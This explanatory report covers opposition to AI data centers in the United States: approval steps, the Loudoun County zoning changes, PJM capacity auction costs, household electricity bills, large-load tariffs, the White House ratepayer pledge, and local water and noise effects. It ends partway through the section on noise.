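# Local and ratepayer opposition to AI data centers and its effect on compute growth

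## What is an AI data center, and who has to approve one?

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computer servers. AI data centers train artificial intelligence models and run them for users, and they use far more electricity than the offices and warehouses that most local planning rules were written for. Since 2025, residents, electricity customers and local officials across the United States have fought proposed AI data centers over power bills, water, noise and tax breaks. How much this opposition can slow the growth of computing capacity, or "compute", depends on what a data center needs and whose approval its developer must get.

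### What is inside, and how much power it uses

The main component of an AI data center is the accelerator, a chip that performs the many parallel calculations AI models depend on. Accelerators sit in racks, which are steel cabinets roughly the size of a wardrobe. One current rack, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, draws 190 to 230 kilowatts, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026). Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, about as much as 130 to 150 portable space heaters produce, and cooling equipment must remove it continuously. Transformers step down the voltage from the grid, and batteries supply power during an outage until standby generators start.

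Engineers measure the overhead by dividing all the energy a site uses by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. Mughees and colleagues calculate that at a ratio of 1.1 to 1.2, cooling and electrical losses take about 9 to 17% of the total. The rest goes to computing, so better cooling can reduce such a site's demand only slightly. Training can keep thousands of accelerators near full power for days or months. One large model, Llama 3 405B, used 16,000 of them. The resulting load on the grid is steady, much like that of a large factory that runs around the clock.

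A data center's size is usually measured by its power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), where 1 GW is 1,000 MW. An average American household uses roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, or about 1.2 kilowatts on average. A data center running at 100 MW around the clock therefore uses as much electricity as about 83,000 households, and one running at 1 GW uses as much as about 830,000. Few sites draw their full rating all the time, so actual use is usually lower. According to the law firm Foley's *Data Center Development Series*, a single development needs 100 to 500 MW or more. All the data centers in the United States together used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, an average of 20 GW, so one campus running at 1 GW all year would have added 5%.

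### The approvals, in order

"No single agency approves a data center" is the subtitle of the Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026), and the same holds in other states. The details vary, and several steps usually run at once, but the typical order is this:

| Stage | Who decides | Where the public comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Land option or purchase | Developer and landowner | Nowhere |
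| Rezoning or special permit | Planning commission recommends; city council or county board votes | Public hearings before the vote |
| Power contract and grid connection | Utility and grid operator; state utility commission for some contracts and lines | Sometimes a public docket or hearing |
| Air and water permits | State environmental and water agencies | Comment or protest periods; sometimes a hearing |
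| Tax agreement | City or county for property tax; state legislature for sales tax | Through elected officials |
| Financing | Lenders, investors and future tenants | Nowhere |
| Construction | Local building and fire officials | Usually nowhere |
| Switching on | Utility and local inspectors | Usually nowhere |

A developer often begins by buying an option, which is the right to buy a landowner's property later at an agreed price. Neighbors may not learn who the real buyer is. *Data Center Investors Face Growing Risk From Local Opposition* (Painter 2026), written for the research firm Capstone, describes how Google worked through a shell company called Deep Meadow Ventures in Indianapolis. The case also shows how zoning authority is divided. The city's development commission voted 8–1 to recommend the rezoning, but the council had the final decision, and at least 17 of its 25 members had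 come out against the rezoning. Google withdrew minutes before the council's vote.

Many projects never face such a vote. If the zoning code already allows a data center on the land, the use is "by right". Staff check the plans against the written standards, and the project goes ahead if the plans comply. In Utah, this review generally involves no hearing, while a rezoning requires one. Large campuses typically need a rezoning or some other discretionary approval, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Data center development* (2026). A local government can widen or narrow its control over projects by changing what the code allows by right, and the local government most important to the industry did so in 2025.

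### How Loudoun County created a veto

Loudoun County, Virginia, west of Washington, has more data centers than any other place. *Beyond Loudoun* (Janney, 2026) counts about 200 in operation at the end of 2025 and 117 more on the way. *Data Centers in Loudoun*, by the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group that campaigns for tighter limits, attributes the county's lead partly to a quiet ruling in 2000, when the county's zoning administrator classed data centers as office parks, which allowed 25 years of by-right building. Permitted floor space rose from 8.8 million square feet in 2016 to 47 million in 2025, according to the Central Pines Regional Council, a planning body in North Carolina. The county's electricity demand rose from 1 GW in 2018 to 5.33 GW in 2025.

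On March 18, 2025, the Board of Supervisors, the county's elected governing body, voted 7–2 to end by-right approval for data centers. A new data center now needs a special exception, which the law firm McGuireWoods describes in *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles* as a legislative process with staff review and public hearings before both the planning commission and the board. The vote did not ban data centers, but it gave the nine supervisors discretion over projects on land where the code had previously allowed them by right.

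The new power had a large exception. A resolution that accompanied the change let certain applications that the county had accepted before February 12, 2025 continue under the old rules, according to Loudoun County's *Phase 1* project plan. A county supervisor explained in the D.C. Bar's *Data Center Boom* that these applications lose that protection if the design changes substantively. On September 1, 2026, the board postponed a vote on a proposal that would have stopped 23 of these projects, Fitzgerald and Yurrita (2026) reported in *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal*.

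Officials can also use the power to reject a data center to negotiate changes to projects they intend to approve. Painter expected county boards, including Loudoun's, to approve most applications and use their new control over the details. He cited a Loudoun project that won approval after its developer agreed to reduce the floor area. Other governments have since taken similar powers. Atlanta requires a special-use permit for every new data center, and Prince William County, which borders Loudoun, voted unanimously in September 2026 to require one for new sites outside designated zones. Loudoun went further on November 17, 2026 and paused new applications, although the legality of such a pause is doubtful in Virginia. The pause lasts 10 months according to *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications* (Yurrita, 2026), but 12 months according to *Virginia's Loudoun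 County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* (Cornfield, 2026).

### Power, air, water and money

A developer with zoning approval still needs electricity. It asks the local utility to study what new generation, lines and substations the site would require, then signs a contract that commits it to pay. In several metropolitan areas, the wait for a grid connection has reached 7 to 10 years, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). All three work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data center forecasts to investors.

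State utility commissions, which regulate electricity companies, review some of these contracts. In December 2025 Michigan's commission approved two contracts for a 1.4 GW data center near Ann Arbor after receiving more than 5,000 online comments against them. It added conditions meant to keep other customers from paying for new infrastructure. Utah's law on very large loads requires no public notice or comment period for an individual contract, so residents there can miss the review.

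Local boards can still influence the power supply through their decisions on substations, the fenced yards of transformers where high-voltage lines end. In Loudoun, the company Vantage built a data center by right, learned that the utility, Dominion, could not supply it until 2040, and ran it on gas turbines day and night. Neighbors complained for months about the noise and fumes. The state commission, not the county, approves transmission lines, but the county decides on substations, and Dominion wanted one nearby. On November 5, 2026, the supervisors approved it 6–3 after Dominion agreed to connect Vantage in about two years so that it could stop using the turbines, according to All Virginia News' *Loudoun supervisors approve Dominion Golden Substation 6-3* (2026). Opponents doubted that Dominion's promise had been properly documented.

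Turbines and backup generators need an air permit from the state environmental agency. In Utah, the agency takes public comment on a draft permit for at least 30 days, anyone may request a hearing, and air monitoring at the site can add about a year. The public has less opportunity to object to a project's water use. A project that buys water from an existing supplier usually needs no direct review by the state's water-rights office, but one that seeks its own water rights faces a 20-day protest period.

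These permits can delay even a rich company's project. Oracle and the developer STACK planned a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, with two gas plants of its own. The application asked for a limit of just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year for each plant, and 250 tons is the threshold for much stricter review. State officials found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026 the officials ordered a hearing and moved their deadline back three months, citing about 7,155 comments and the applicant's plan to amend its filings. Oracle switched to fuel cells in late April, but those also need gas, and the state land office had refused in March to let the pipeline cross state land. In May the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses interstate gas lines, opened a full review of the pipeline. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029, compared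 with Oracle's own date of early 2027.

Elected bodies set a project's tax terms. A county may lower its property tax or negotiate fixed payments instead, and a state legislature may exempt servers from sales tax, as Virginia's did in 2008. A newly elected board can reopen what an earlier one granted. King George County, Virginia, approved a $6 billion Amazon project with a tax abatement in December 2023, and a new board challenged it early the next year.

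Financing is largely private, but it has to start before the last permit arrives, because transformers and generators take a year or more to deliver and their makers want deposits. Once the permits are granted, the public has little say. Inspectors check the building, and the operator switches it on in phases. Much can still go wrong at this stage for reasons unrelated to local opposition, so a delay alone is not evidence of it. In New Jersey, the developer of a site for the cloud company Nebius promised 100 MW by the end of 2025 but had about 25 MW running in mid-December, because of late deliveries and slow installation.

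### Why a proposal is not yet capacity

Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery. Rodgers Consulting's *General Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026), a chart of the steps in Maryland, lists 12 to 24 months for rezoning, 12 to 18 for a preliminary plan, 6 to 9 each for the site plan and the engineering plans, and 3 to 5 for grading and building permits. Done one after another, these steps take 39 to 65 months before the building goes up, though developers overlap what they can. A site with by-right zoning skips rezoning and saves one to two years, which helps explain both the appeal of Loudoun before 2025 and the stakes of the March vote.

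The project pipeline includes all proposed data centers, from those that have only been announced to those under construction. Most early-stage projects are speculative. Knuhtsen and colleagues treat a project as past the riskiest phase only once it has at least two of three things: secured land, a defined source of power, and approved permits. Developers then order equipment and build the data center before any capacity begins operating.

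It takes little to announce a data center, and a developer who needs one site may pursue several. In April 2026 the operator of the main Texas grid was assessing requests from large users for more than 410 GW, over 87% of it for data centers. The grid's record peak demand is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues regard 311 GW of the requested demand as phantom. Their customers pay them to separate real projects from speculative ones, so they have some interest in stressing the difference, but requests for nearly five times the record peak are evidence enough that many of the projects are speculative. When a county rejects a 1 GW proposal, future compute may therefore shrink by 1 GW, or not at all if the project would never have been built or the developer builds it elsewhere.

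### From Northern Virginia to the whole country

Organized opposition grew in Northern Virginia, where data centers stood closest together. Conservation and homeowners' groups there formed the Data Center Reform Coalition in 2023. *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, a Data Center Watch survey of local resistance, counted 42 active groups in the state by March 2025. In June 2023, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials over a data center. Peculiar, Missouri, removed data centers from its zoning code in October 2024, and a month later voters in Warrenton, Virginia, ousted the council members who had backed an Amazon project. By January 2026, Painter counted at least eight towns and counties in Georgia and four counties in Indiana that had banned new data center construction. Oklahoma City passed an emergency moratorium, a temporary freeze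 on applications, that April, and several Maryland counties adopted pauses over the summer. By late 2026, opposition had led to hundreds of local moratoriums, a statewide pause in New York and 41 local ballot measures.

It is hard to tell from the number of defeated projects whether local opposition has reduced the total amount of compute, delayed it, or moved it elsewhere. In May 2024, the developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion project west of Phoenix under pressure from residents. In August, it announced a similar project in the same area, this time with the mayor's support. Other developers wait and reapply, and some give up for good.

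## Do data centers raise household electricity bills?

Data centers do not seem to have raised electricity bills in the average state through 2024, though many residents who fight them expect higher bills. In PJM, the grid region that stretches from New Jersey to Illinois and includes Northern Virginia, data centers have added substantially to power costs since June 2025. The effect depends mostly on how much spare supply a region has and how it sets prices.

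### How a large new user changes other customers' bills

An electricity bill combines several costs, and a data center affects each differently. The first is the electricity itself. Grid operators run the cheapest power plants first and add more expensive ones as demand rises. In a wholesale market, the most expensive plant running usually sets the price that every plant receives. Some regions also have a capacity market, an auction in which the grid operator pays power plants to be available in a future year. A data center increases the capacity the operator must buy. It may also need new power lines, substations or power plants, and the utility recovers their cost through its rates over decades.

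Data centers can also lower household bills by sharing fixed costs. Existing poles, wires and power plants cost about the same whether they deliver a little more electricity or a little less, so if a data center helps pay for them, other customers' share falls.

The average price therefore rises if each unit of electricity for the new user costs more to supply than the current average price, and falls if it costs less. Suppose a system sells 100 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year for $15 billion, or 15 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), and data centers buy another 10 TWh. If serving them costs an extra 12 cents per kWh, total costs rise to $16.2 billion and the average price falls to about 14.7 cents. If it costs 20 cents per kWh, the total rises to $17 billion and the average price to about 15.5 cents. A household that uses 10,500 kWh a year would save about $29 a year in the first case and pay about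 $48 more in the second.

The average price of electricity can fall even while some customers pay more to subsidize others. Suppose the data centers cost 12 cents per kWh to serve but negotiate a price of 10 cents. The average still falls to 14.7 cents, but everyone else's price rises to 15.2 cents to cover the $200 million shortfall. State utility commissions decide how to divide costs among households, businesses and industry, so a favorable contract for a data center can affect household bills as much as the cost of the power does.

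In wholesale markets, new demand can also raise the price of power that other customers were already buying. In the example, data centers that cost 12 cents per kWh to serve and pay the 15-cent average contribute a surplus of $300 million. If their demand also raises the price of the original 100 TWh by 0.3 cents per kWh, the increase cancels that surplus. The owners of existing plants collect the increase even if their own costs have not changed.

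### The national record through 2024

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimate in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that data centers modestly lowered residential electricity prices between 2015 and 2024. Developers added 21.3 GW of data center capacity over those ten years, excluding cryptocurrency sites, according to the commercial database the paper uses.

Comparing electricity prices in states with many and few data centers could be misleading. Developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap, which would make data centers appear to lower prices. They may also choose states whose utilities connect new customers quickly, and if those utilities have higher costs, data centers would appear to raise prices. Watten and colleagues therefore needed an instrument, a variable that influenced where data centers went but had no other connection to recent electricity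 prices.

The study predicts data center capacity using the length of each state's interstate highways in the 1947 federal plan. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which tend to follow interstates. Highways also attracted people and businesses, which affect electricity prices in other ways, so the calculation holds each state's population and economic output constant throughout. It then compares the predicted capacity with the revenue utilities collected from households. This comparison also holds household electricity sales constant, so a change in revenue is a change in average price.

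Watten and colleagues' main estimate is that 10% more data center capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4% (95% confidence interval, about 0.1% to 1.2%). Prices for commercial and industrial customers fell by less. They also found that when businesses in a state bought more electricity, households tended to pay slightly less for a given amount. Widespread subsidies from households to businesses would have the opposite effect. But this pattern is for all businesses combined, and may not hold for a data center with a specially negotiated contract.

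The size of the estimated fall is uncertain. The highway plan predicts data center capacity only weakly. Its first-stage F statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, is about 7.8, below the customary threshold of 10. Watten and colleagues still rejected a zero effect using a test designed for weak instruments, but an ordinary regression that follows each state over time gives an effect less than a tenth as large. When they restricted the sample to 2019 to 2024, the instrument was much stronger (an F of 21.6) and the estimated effect was half as large as in the full sample. When they compared changes from one year to the next, they found no effect, which they interpret as a sign that the benefit takes time to appear.

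The paper's most striking figure is that data centers lowered the average residential customer's rates by 6% between 2019 and 2024. That figure relies on the estimate for the whole decade, and the smaller estimate for 2019 to 2024 would imply a fall of just under 3%.

A highway plan from 1947 also does not change from year to year, so the main estimate depends on differences between states in the same region. States with a lot of highway for their population tend to be large and thinly settled, which could affect the cost of electricity regardless of data centers. Watten and colleagues got similar results when they left out California or accounted for new wind, solar, gas and storage plants, but these checks do not remove the problem. The study is good evidence against a large general increase in household rates before 2025, but weaker evidence that data centers made electricity cheaper.

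Two of the three authors work at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which electric utilities support. Utilities profit from building to meet new demand and benefit when the public believes that growth lowers bills. These ties are a reason to give weight to the versions of the estimate that showed little or no effect, though they do not invalidate the estimate.

Electricity price trends also give little support to the idea that data centers drove up rates nationally. Average rates rose 5.2% a year from 2021 to 2024, slightly less than the 5.8% annual rise in core consumer prices that Watten and colleagues use for comparison. They cite an earlier study by Ryan Wiser and four colleagues, *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (2025), which found that the recent increases were concentrated in the Northeast and on the West Coast. California's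 average price rose nearly 40%, largely because of wildfire costs. The study also found that states with growing electricity demand tended to have below-average price increases. This does not show that growth lowered prices, because cheap power may have attracted the new demand. Virginia, where data centers use more than 20% of the electricity, had a price increase close to the average.

### PJM's capacity auctions

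The EPRI study's data end before the change that gave opponents in the eastern states their strongest argument. PJM Interconnection runs the power grid and wholesale markets for 13 states and the District of Columbia. In its capacity auction, PJM forecasts peak demand for a year beginning June 1, adds a reserve, and accepts offers from power plants and from customers willing to cut their use. Every accepted seller receives the same price, so when supply is tight, a small increase in demand can raise payments to all of them.

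The table's prices and totals come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Its demand figures come from the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that watches PJM's markets for abuse and design flaws.

| Year beginning June 1 | Price per MW per day | Total payments | Data center demand in PJM's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | – |
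| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 7.9 GW |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 12.0 GW |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 17.1 GW |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 21.5 GW |

Monitoring Analytics estimates the effect of data centers by comparing each auction's cost with what it would have been without their demand. It attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the latest auction, held in the summer of 2026, to data centers, or 38%. Over the four auctions since prices jumped, it attributes $29.4 billion to them, or 46% of all payments. It also notes that data centers did not cause the whole increase. For example, PJM changed how it measures each plant's contribution to reliability in the same year that prices first jumped.

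Customers will not necessarily pay the full $16.4 billion. PJM points out that some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts, which protect them from the auction price. But a price cap limited prices in the last three auctions, so the measured effect of data centers is smaller than it would have been without the cap. The cap resulted from an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, it lowered the cost of one of those auctions by about $3.2 billion.

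PJM buys capacity in advance based on demand forecasts, so much of the money is for data centers that do not exist yet. In the December 2025 auction, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion in capacity costs to data centers, including about $6.2 billion for sites not yet built, Utility Dive reported. Since many proposals are speculative, customers may pay for capacity that no data center ever uses.

### How much of this reaches a household?

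The higher capacity prices took effect in June 2025. From then until the end of the year, capacity cost more each month than transmission, reversing the previous order, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). The monitor's breakdown of wholesale costs for the first half of 2026 shows how large the change was:

| Cost per megawatt-hour | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 | Increase |
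|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $49.21 | $72.68 | $23.47 |
| Capacity | $6.39 | $19.61 | $13.22 |
| Transmission | $18.82 | $19.88 | $1.06 |
| Other | $1.73 | $2.32 | $0.59 |
| Total | $76.16 | $114.50 | $38.34 |

The price of capacity tripled, but energy accounted for more than 60% of the total increase. Some of that came from a winter spike, with energy costing $155 per megawatt-hour in January 2026, compared with $40 to $48 in each month from March to June. Energy costs had already risen in 2025, and fuel and other consumables explained most of that year's rise through September, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Price Surge Raises Big Questions About Market Competitiveness in 2025*. Data centers therefore don't explain the entire increase in a PJM household's bill.

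The monitor calculates that data centers, through the capacity market alone, added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to the wholesale price in the first seven months of 2026, or 9% of that price (Utility Dive, 2026). If a utility passed this on evenly, a household using 10,500 kWh a year would pay about $110 more a year, or $9 a month. The actual amount depends on the utility's own plants and contracts and on how the state divides costs among customers.

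The estimate also leaves out any effect on energy and transmission prices. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that customers are paying for those increases too. The monitor has not put a comparable number on them, so $110 is better read as a partial estimate of the cost.

High capacity prices should attract new power plants, which would eventually bring prices down. So far they have attracted very few. In the latest auction, new plants and upgrades to existing ones supplied only 525 MW, down from 774 MW in the previous auction, while the data center demand in PJM's forecast grew by 4.4 GW. The auction fell 6.8 GW short of PJM's reliability requirement. PJM warns that the cap on capacity prices can discourage investment. New Jersey's utility regulator gives more weight to obstacles outside the market. Its report, *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*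 (Lahvis, Kogishi et al., 2026), finds that these obstacles are preventing developers from adding supply at the speed and scale PJM needs.

### Why the findings differ

The EPRI study measures what households in different states paid over a decade when most regions had spare capacity. The monitor measures wholesale costs in one region after its spare capacity had largely run out. Both calculations could be right, since data centers could lower the average price when there is spare capacity and raise it when there is little left.

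Watten and colleagues warn that this could happen. Their argument depends on utilities being able to build new supply at a reasonable cost, and they list as obstacles a backlog of gas turbine orders, transformer shortages, tariffs on solar panels, and stalled federal approvals for wind and solar projects. If data centers use less power than expected, utilities may also find they have overbuilt and have to spread the cost over fewer sales than planned.

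They nevertheless argue that new supply is cheap enough to lower average prices. By their calculation, the fixed cost of a new gas plant is less than 4 cents per kWh even after a 60% rise in construction costs. With fuel and operating costs added, the total is still below average retail rates. This argument is reasonable for a regulated utility that owns its power plants, because a new data center can share the cost of the old plants without changing what the utility paid for them.

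In an auction market, the same data center can also raise the price paid to existing power plants. Watten and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to their model that when demand grows sharply, customers pay more to every existing generator without a fixed contract. This happened in PJM. As a result, the cost to other customers may be large even when the cost of supplying the new user is modest.

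The EPRI study would also have trouble detecting such an increase, even with newer data. PJM's auction price applies across much of the region, so a data center in Virginia can raise capacity costs in Ohio and New Jersey. A study that compares states with more and fewer data centers will miss much of this shared cost. Watten and colleagues tested for effects on neighboring states and found none that was statistically significant, but their instrument was almost useless for that purpose, with an F statistic below 1.

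Canary Media, a news site that covers clean energy, reaches a similar conclusion: data centers are not yet directly raising costs in most regions, but customers in PJM are already paying for their expected growth. Other regions could follow if demand outpaces supply. Data centers have also become more likely to raise natural gas prices nationally. In 2024, they indirectly used about 2% of the country's gas, too little to move the price much while exports linked the American market to the rest of the world. Watten and colleagues note that the 2026 blockade of the Strait of Hormuz pushed American export terminals to their limits and cut that link, which leaves domestic gas prices more sensitive to domestic demand.

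Forecasts suggest that prices in PJM will stay high. New Jersey regulators cite a projected rise in PJM's peak summer demand from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW by 2030. Traders seem to expect energy to stay expensive but not to rise much further. In early September 2026, contracts for daytime power at a major PJM trading point cost about $84 per megawatt-hour for 2027, $85 for 2028 and $82 for 2029, according to ENGIE Resources' *PJM Market update* (2026). These prices exclude capacity and new transmission lines, where the cost of rapid growth is more likely to appear.

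### What large-load tariffs can and cannot do

The most established remedy is a large-load tariff, a separate set of prices and contract terms for very large electricity users. It is mainly meant to keep other customers from paying for equipment that a data center requested but did not use. Typical terms include a long contract and a minimum bill, which the data center owes however little power it uses.

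Suppose the lines and substation for a 500 MW data center cost a utility $40 million a year, which it expects to recover through charges on the power it delivers. If the data center uses only half the expected power, it pays $20 million, and other customers may have to cover the rest. With a minimum bill set at 80% of the expected charges, the data center owes at least $32 million, and other customers would have to cover at most $8 million. A deposit or guarantee protects those customers if the company goes bankrupt or leaves.

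According to Watten and colleagues, states including Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have pursued commitments of this kind. Once a state commission approves a tariff or contract, its terms bind both the utility and the data center, which makes it much stronger than a public promise. But if the commission underestimates the cost of new equipment or sets the minimum bill too low, other customers still bear part of the risk.

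A state tariff also cannot undo an increase in a regional auction price. At $325 per megawatt per day, capacity for the 21.5 GW of data center demand in PJM's latest forecast would cost about $2.5 billion a year. The monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the auction's cost to data centers. Even if data centers paid the full $2.5 billion, other customers would still pay roughly $3.8 billion, because the added demand raised the price of everyone's capacity. This estimate is rough, and utilities with their own plants would avoid part of the cost.

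### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, seven companies signed a pledge at the White House to keep the cost of their data centers off household bills. They were Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), they agreed to:

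- build, bring or buy enough new power supply for their data centers and pay its full cost
- pay for all the grid upgrades their data centers require
- negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay for the power and equipment brought online for them whether or not they use it
- invest in local jobs and training
- coordinate with grid operators and, where possible, offer their backup generators during shortages

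The pledge's grid and rate commitments closely resemble a good large-load tariff. Its commitment on new supply goes further, because a data center that adds as much generation as it uses puts less pressure on wholesale prices. But the pledge sets no deadline for that supply, so a data center could draw power from the grid for years before a matching plant is ready.

Nothing in the pledge's text makes the promises enforceable. It sets no penalties, names no agency to check compliance, and leaves the companies to negotiate their rates "voluntarily". The White House's accompanying *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) uses stronger language, saying that the companies "guarantee" their energy needs will not increase household electricity costs. It declares the commitments national policy but gives customers whose bills rise no way to hold a company to the guarantee. Developers that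 did not sign have promised nothing, although a signatory that rents their buildings could require similar terms.

A company's promise to cover the cost of serving its data center becomes binding when the company writes it into a contract with the utility or when a state commission makes it a condition of approval, as Michigan's did for the 1.4 GW project near Ann Arbor. Residents therefore need to see the contract to know whether the company will cover that cost, but parts of these contracts are often confidential.

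Even a company that keeps its word may be unable to deliver the result the pledge guarantees. Colman, Miller and Long (2026) reported in *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge* that energy market experts doubted from the start that it would shield households. Bowring argued in an interview with Utility Dive that the companies cannot meet the pledge under PJM's current rules, because their demand enters the same auction as everyone else's and raises the common price.

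### Taking data centers out of the common auction

Bowring wants data centers to contract for their own power plants. For those that cannot, PJM would hold a separate auction and sign 15-year contracts for the capacity they need. Data centers would then pay the price their own demand creates, and a project that was never built would not add to household bills. The proposal addresses the problem better than a state tariff or a voluntary pledge. It might also make power considerably more expensive for new data centers, since they would no longer share the cost of scarce supply with everyone else.

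The PJM Legislators Collaborative, a group of state lawmakers, wants PJM to leave large loads out of the capacity auction until they bring their own supply, and to cut their power before other customers' in a shortage. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, has similarly proposed letting data centers connect as quickly as they like but giving them only interruptible service until they bring their own capacity. A data center with batteries or backup generators could accept occasional interruptions, but companies that want to run expensive chips around the clock have reason to resist.

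PJM chose a more limited approach. In the summer of 2026 it asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which also regulates wholesale electricity markets, to approve a "backstop" auction for additional supply. PJM warned that the plan's success depended on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*. FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay. PJM had planned to accept offers from September 30 but postponed the auction, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*.

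PJM's regular capacity auction for the year beginning in June 2029 is due in December 2026. In November, state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay the auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast, warning of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

In *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030*, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026) asked PJM in August to prevent excessive prices, citing PJM's new process for vetting large-load forecasts and the "adverse and worsening climate for local approvals of data centers". PJM usually completes its new forecast in February, so if it holds the auction in December, it may buy capacity for projects that counties have already refused or are about to refuse. Households in those counties would help pay for that capacity.

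A lower demand forecast would not immediately reduce capacity prices unless the cut were large. PJM's last auction hit the price cap and still fell 6.8 GW short of the reliability requirement. If supply stayed the same, PJM would probably have to cut its forecast by several gigawatts before the price fell below the cap. If one county refused a 1 GW campus, that would reduce the shortage but probably wouldn't lower capacity prices.

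## What do host communities lose and gain in water, quiet, clean air and taxes?

Higher capacity prices affect customers hundreds of miles from the nearest data center, while water shortages, noise and exhaust affect the people who live close to one. Local tax revenue is supposed to make up for these local harms. Water use and noise depend heavily on the site's design, so they can differ enormously between data centers of the same size. Pollution from on-site power plants is harder to avoid because it grows with the amount of computing, as does the sales tax revenue that many states give up.

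### Water

In evaporative cooling, water carries the servers' heat to an outdoor tower, where some of the water evaporates and takes the heat with it. This uses relatively little electricity, but the operator has to keep replacing the lost water. A closed loop recirculates the same water past the equipment. If fans cool that water with outside air, the site loses almost none of it, but the fans and chillers use more electricity, especially in hot weather.

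A data center's water use depends heavily on its cooling system. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) adapts estimates from an earlier study. A data center with water-cooled chillers and evaporative towers uses about 1.9 liters (half a gallon) of water per kilowatt-hour of electricity, while one with air-cooled chillers uses about 0.03 liters. At 100 MW around the clock, that is about 1.2 million gallons a day with evaporative cooling and 20,000 gallons with air-cooled chillers.

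Residents can't judge how much water a data center will use from a developer's promise of a "closed loop", because the term may describe only the pipes inside the building. They also need to know how the heat leaves the site. In the same estimates, a site with liquid-cooled servers uses 1.75 liters of water per kilowatt-hour if it sends the heat to an evaporative system, and 0.14 liters if it uses a dry cooler that needs extra water only in hot weather.

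Dry cooling also moves some water use to power plants, which need cooling too. Generating electricity from natural gas takes about 1.2 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. Including this, the evaporative data center uses about 3.1 liters per kilowatt-hour and the air-cooled one about 1.2. The air-cooled site would have to use more than two and a half times as much electricity to use more water in total. Dry cooling therefore saves water overall on a gas-powered grid, but it increases electricity demand and the resulting pollution.

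The effect on a town depends on the size of its water system. *Beyond PUE* (Sultana and Ahmed, 2026) describes how the developers of Project Cardinal, a 14-building campus in Yorkville, Illinois, have changed their water forecast several times. Yorkville had about 21,500 residents at the 2020 census. If they use the national average of about 82 gallons per person per day at home, together they use roughly 1.8 million gallons a day. The table compares each forecast with that estimate.

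| Date of forecast | Gallons per day | Compared with estimated household use |
|---|---|---|
| Initial proposal | 500,000 | 28% |
| September 2025 | 310,000 | 18% |
| October 2025 | 350,000 | 20% |
| July 2026 | 42,500 | 2% |

The last forecast is for an air-cooled, closed-loop design. Yorkville's concern about water was reasonable under the original plan, and the redesign would largely resolve it. The city has also made the promise partly enforceable, since the developer owes penalties if the campus uses more than 71,400 gallons in a day. A daily limit is useful because cooling systems often need the most water on hot days, when households also use more.

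Meta's data center in DeKalb, Illinois, has a higher cap of 200,000 gallons a day, about 6% of estimated household use in the city of roughly 40,000 people. City staff read the meter, so officials can check compliance without relying on Meta's figures. CyrusOne has said it intends to use closed-loop cooling at its 600 MW project in Sangamon County, Illinois, but Sultana and Ahmed found no public cap or metering arrangement. They also cite a 2024 industry survey in which only 41% of operators tracked their water use.

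The risk to water supplies is greatest in small systems. Rogers, Ota and colleagues (2026) write in *The Infrastructure Equation* that data centers in Georgia may need as much as 25% of a local community's supply. They take this figure from a 2023 article and name no community, so it is better read as a possible extreme than as a typical share. They explain that a town's demand usually grows gradually with its population, but a data center can add a large amount at once and force the utility to expand its pipes and treatment plant early. Residents may then pay higher water rates. Data centers also often use drinking-quality water. Of the 7.7 billion gallons in Google's company-wide figures, 78% was potable.

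### Noise

Much of a data center's noise comes from machines that run at a constant speed. Each fan blade pushes a pulse of air as it passes, so a six-blade fan turning 1,180 times a minute produces 118 pulses a second, which neighbors hear as a low tone at 118 hertz (Hz). Transformers add a hum at 120 Hz, twice the frequency of the American power grid. On-site gas turbines produce a continuous rumble and whine, and backup generators add louder but intermittent noise when operators test them.

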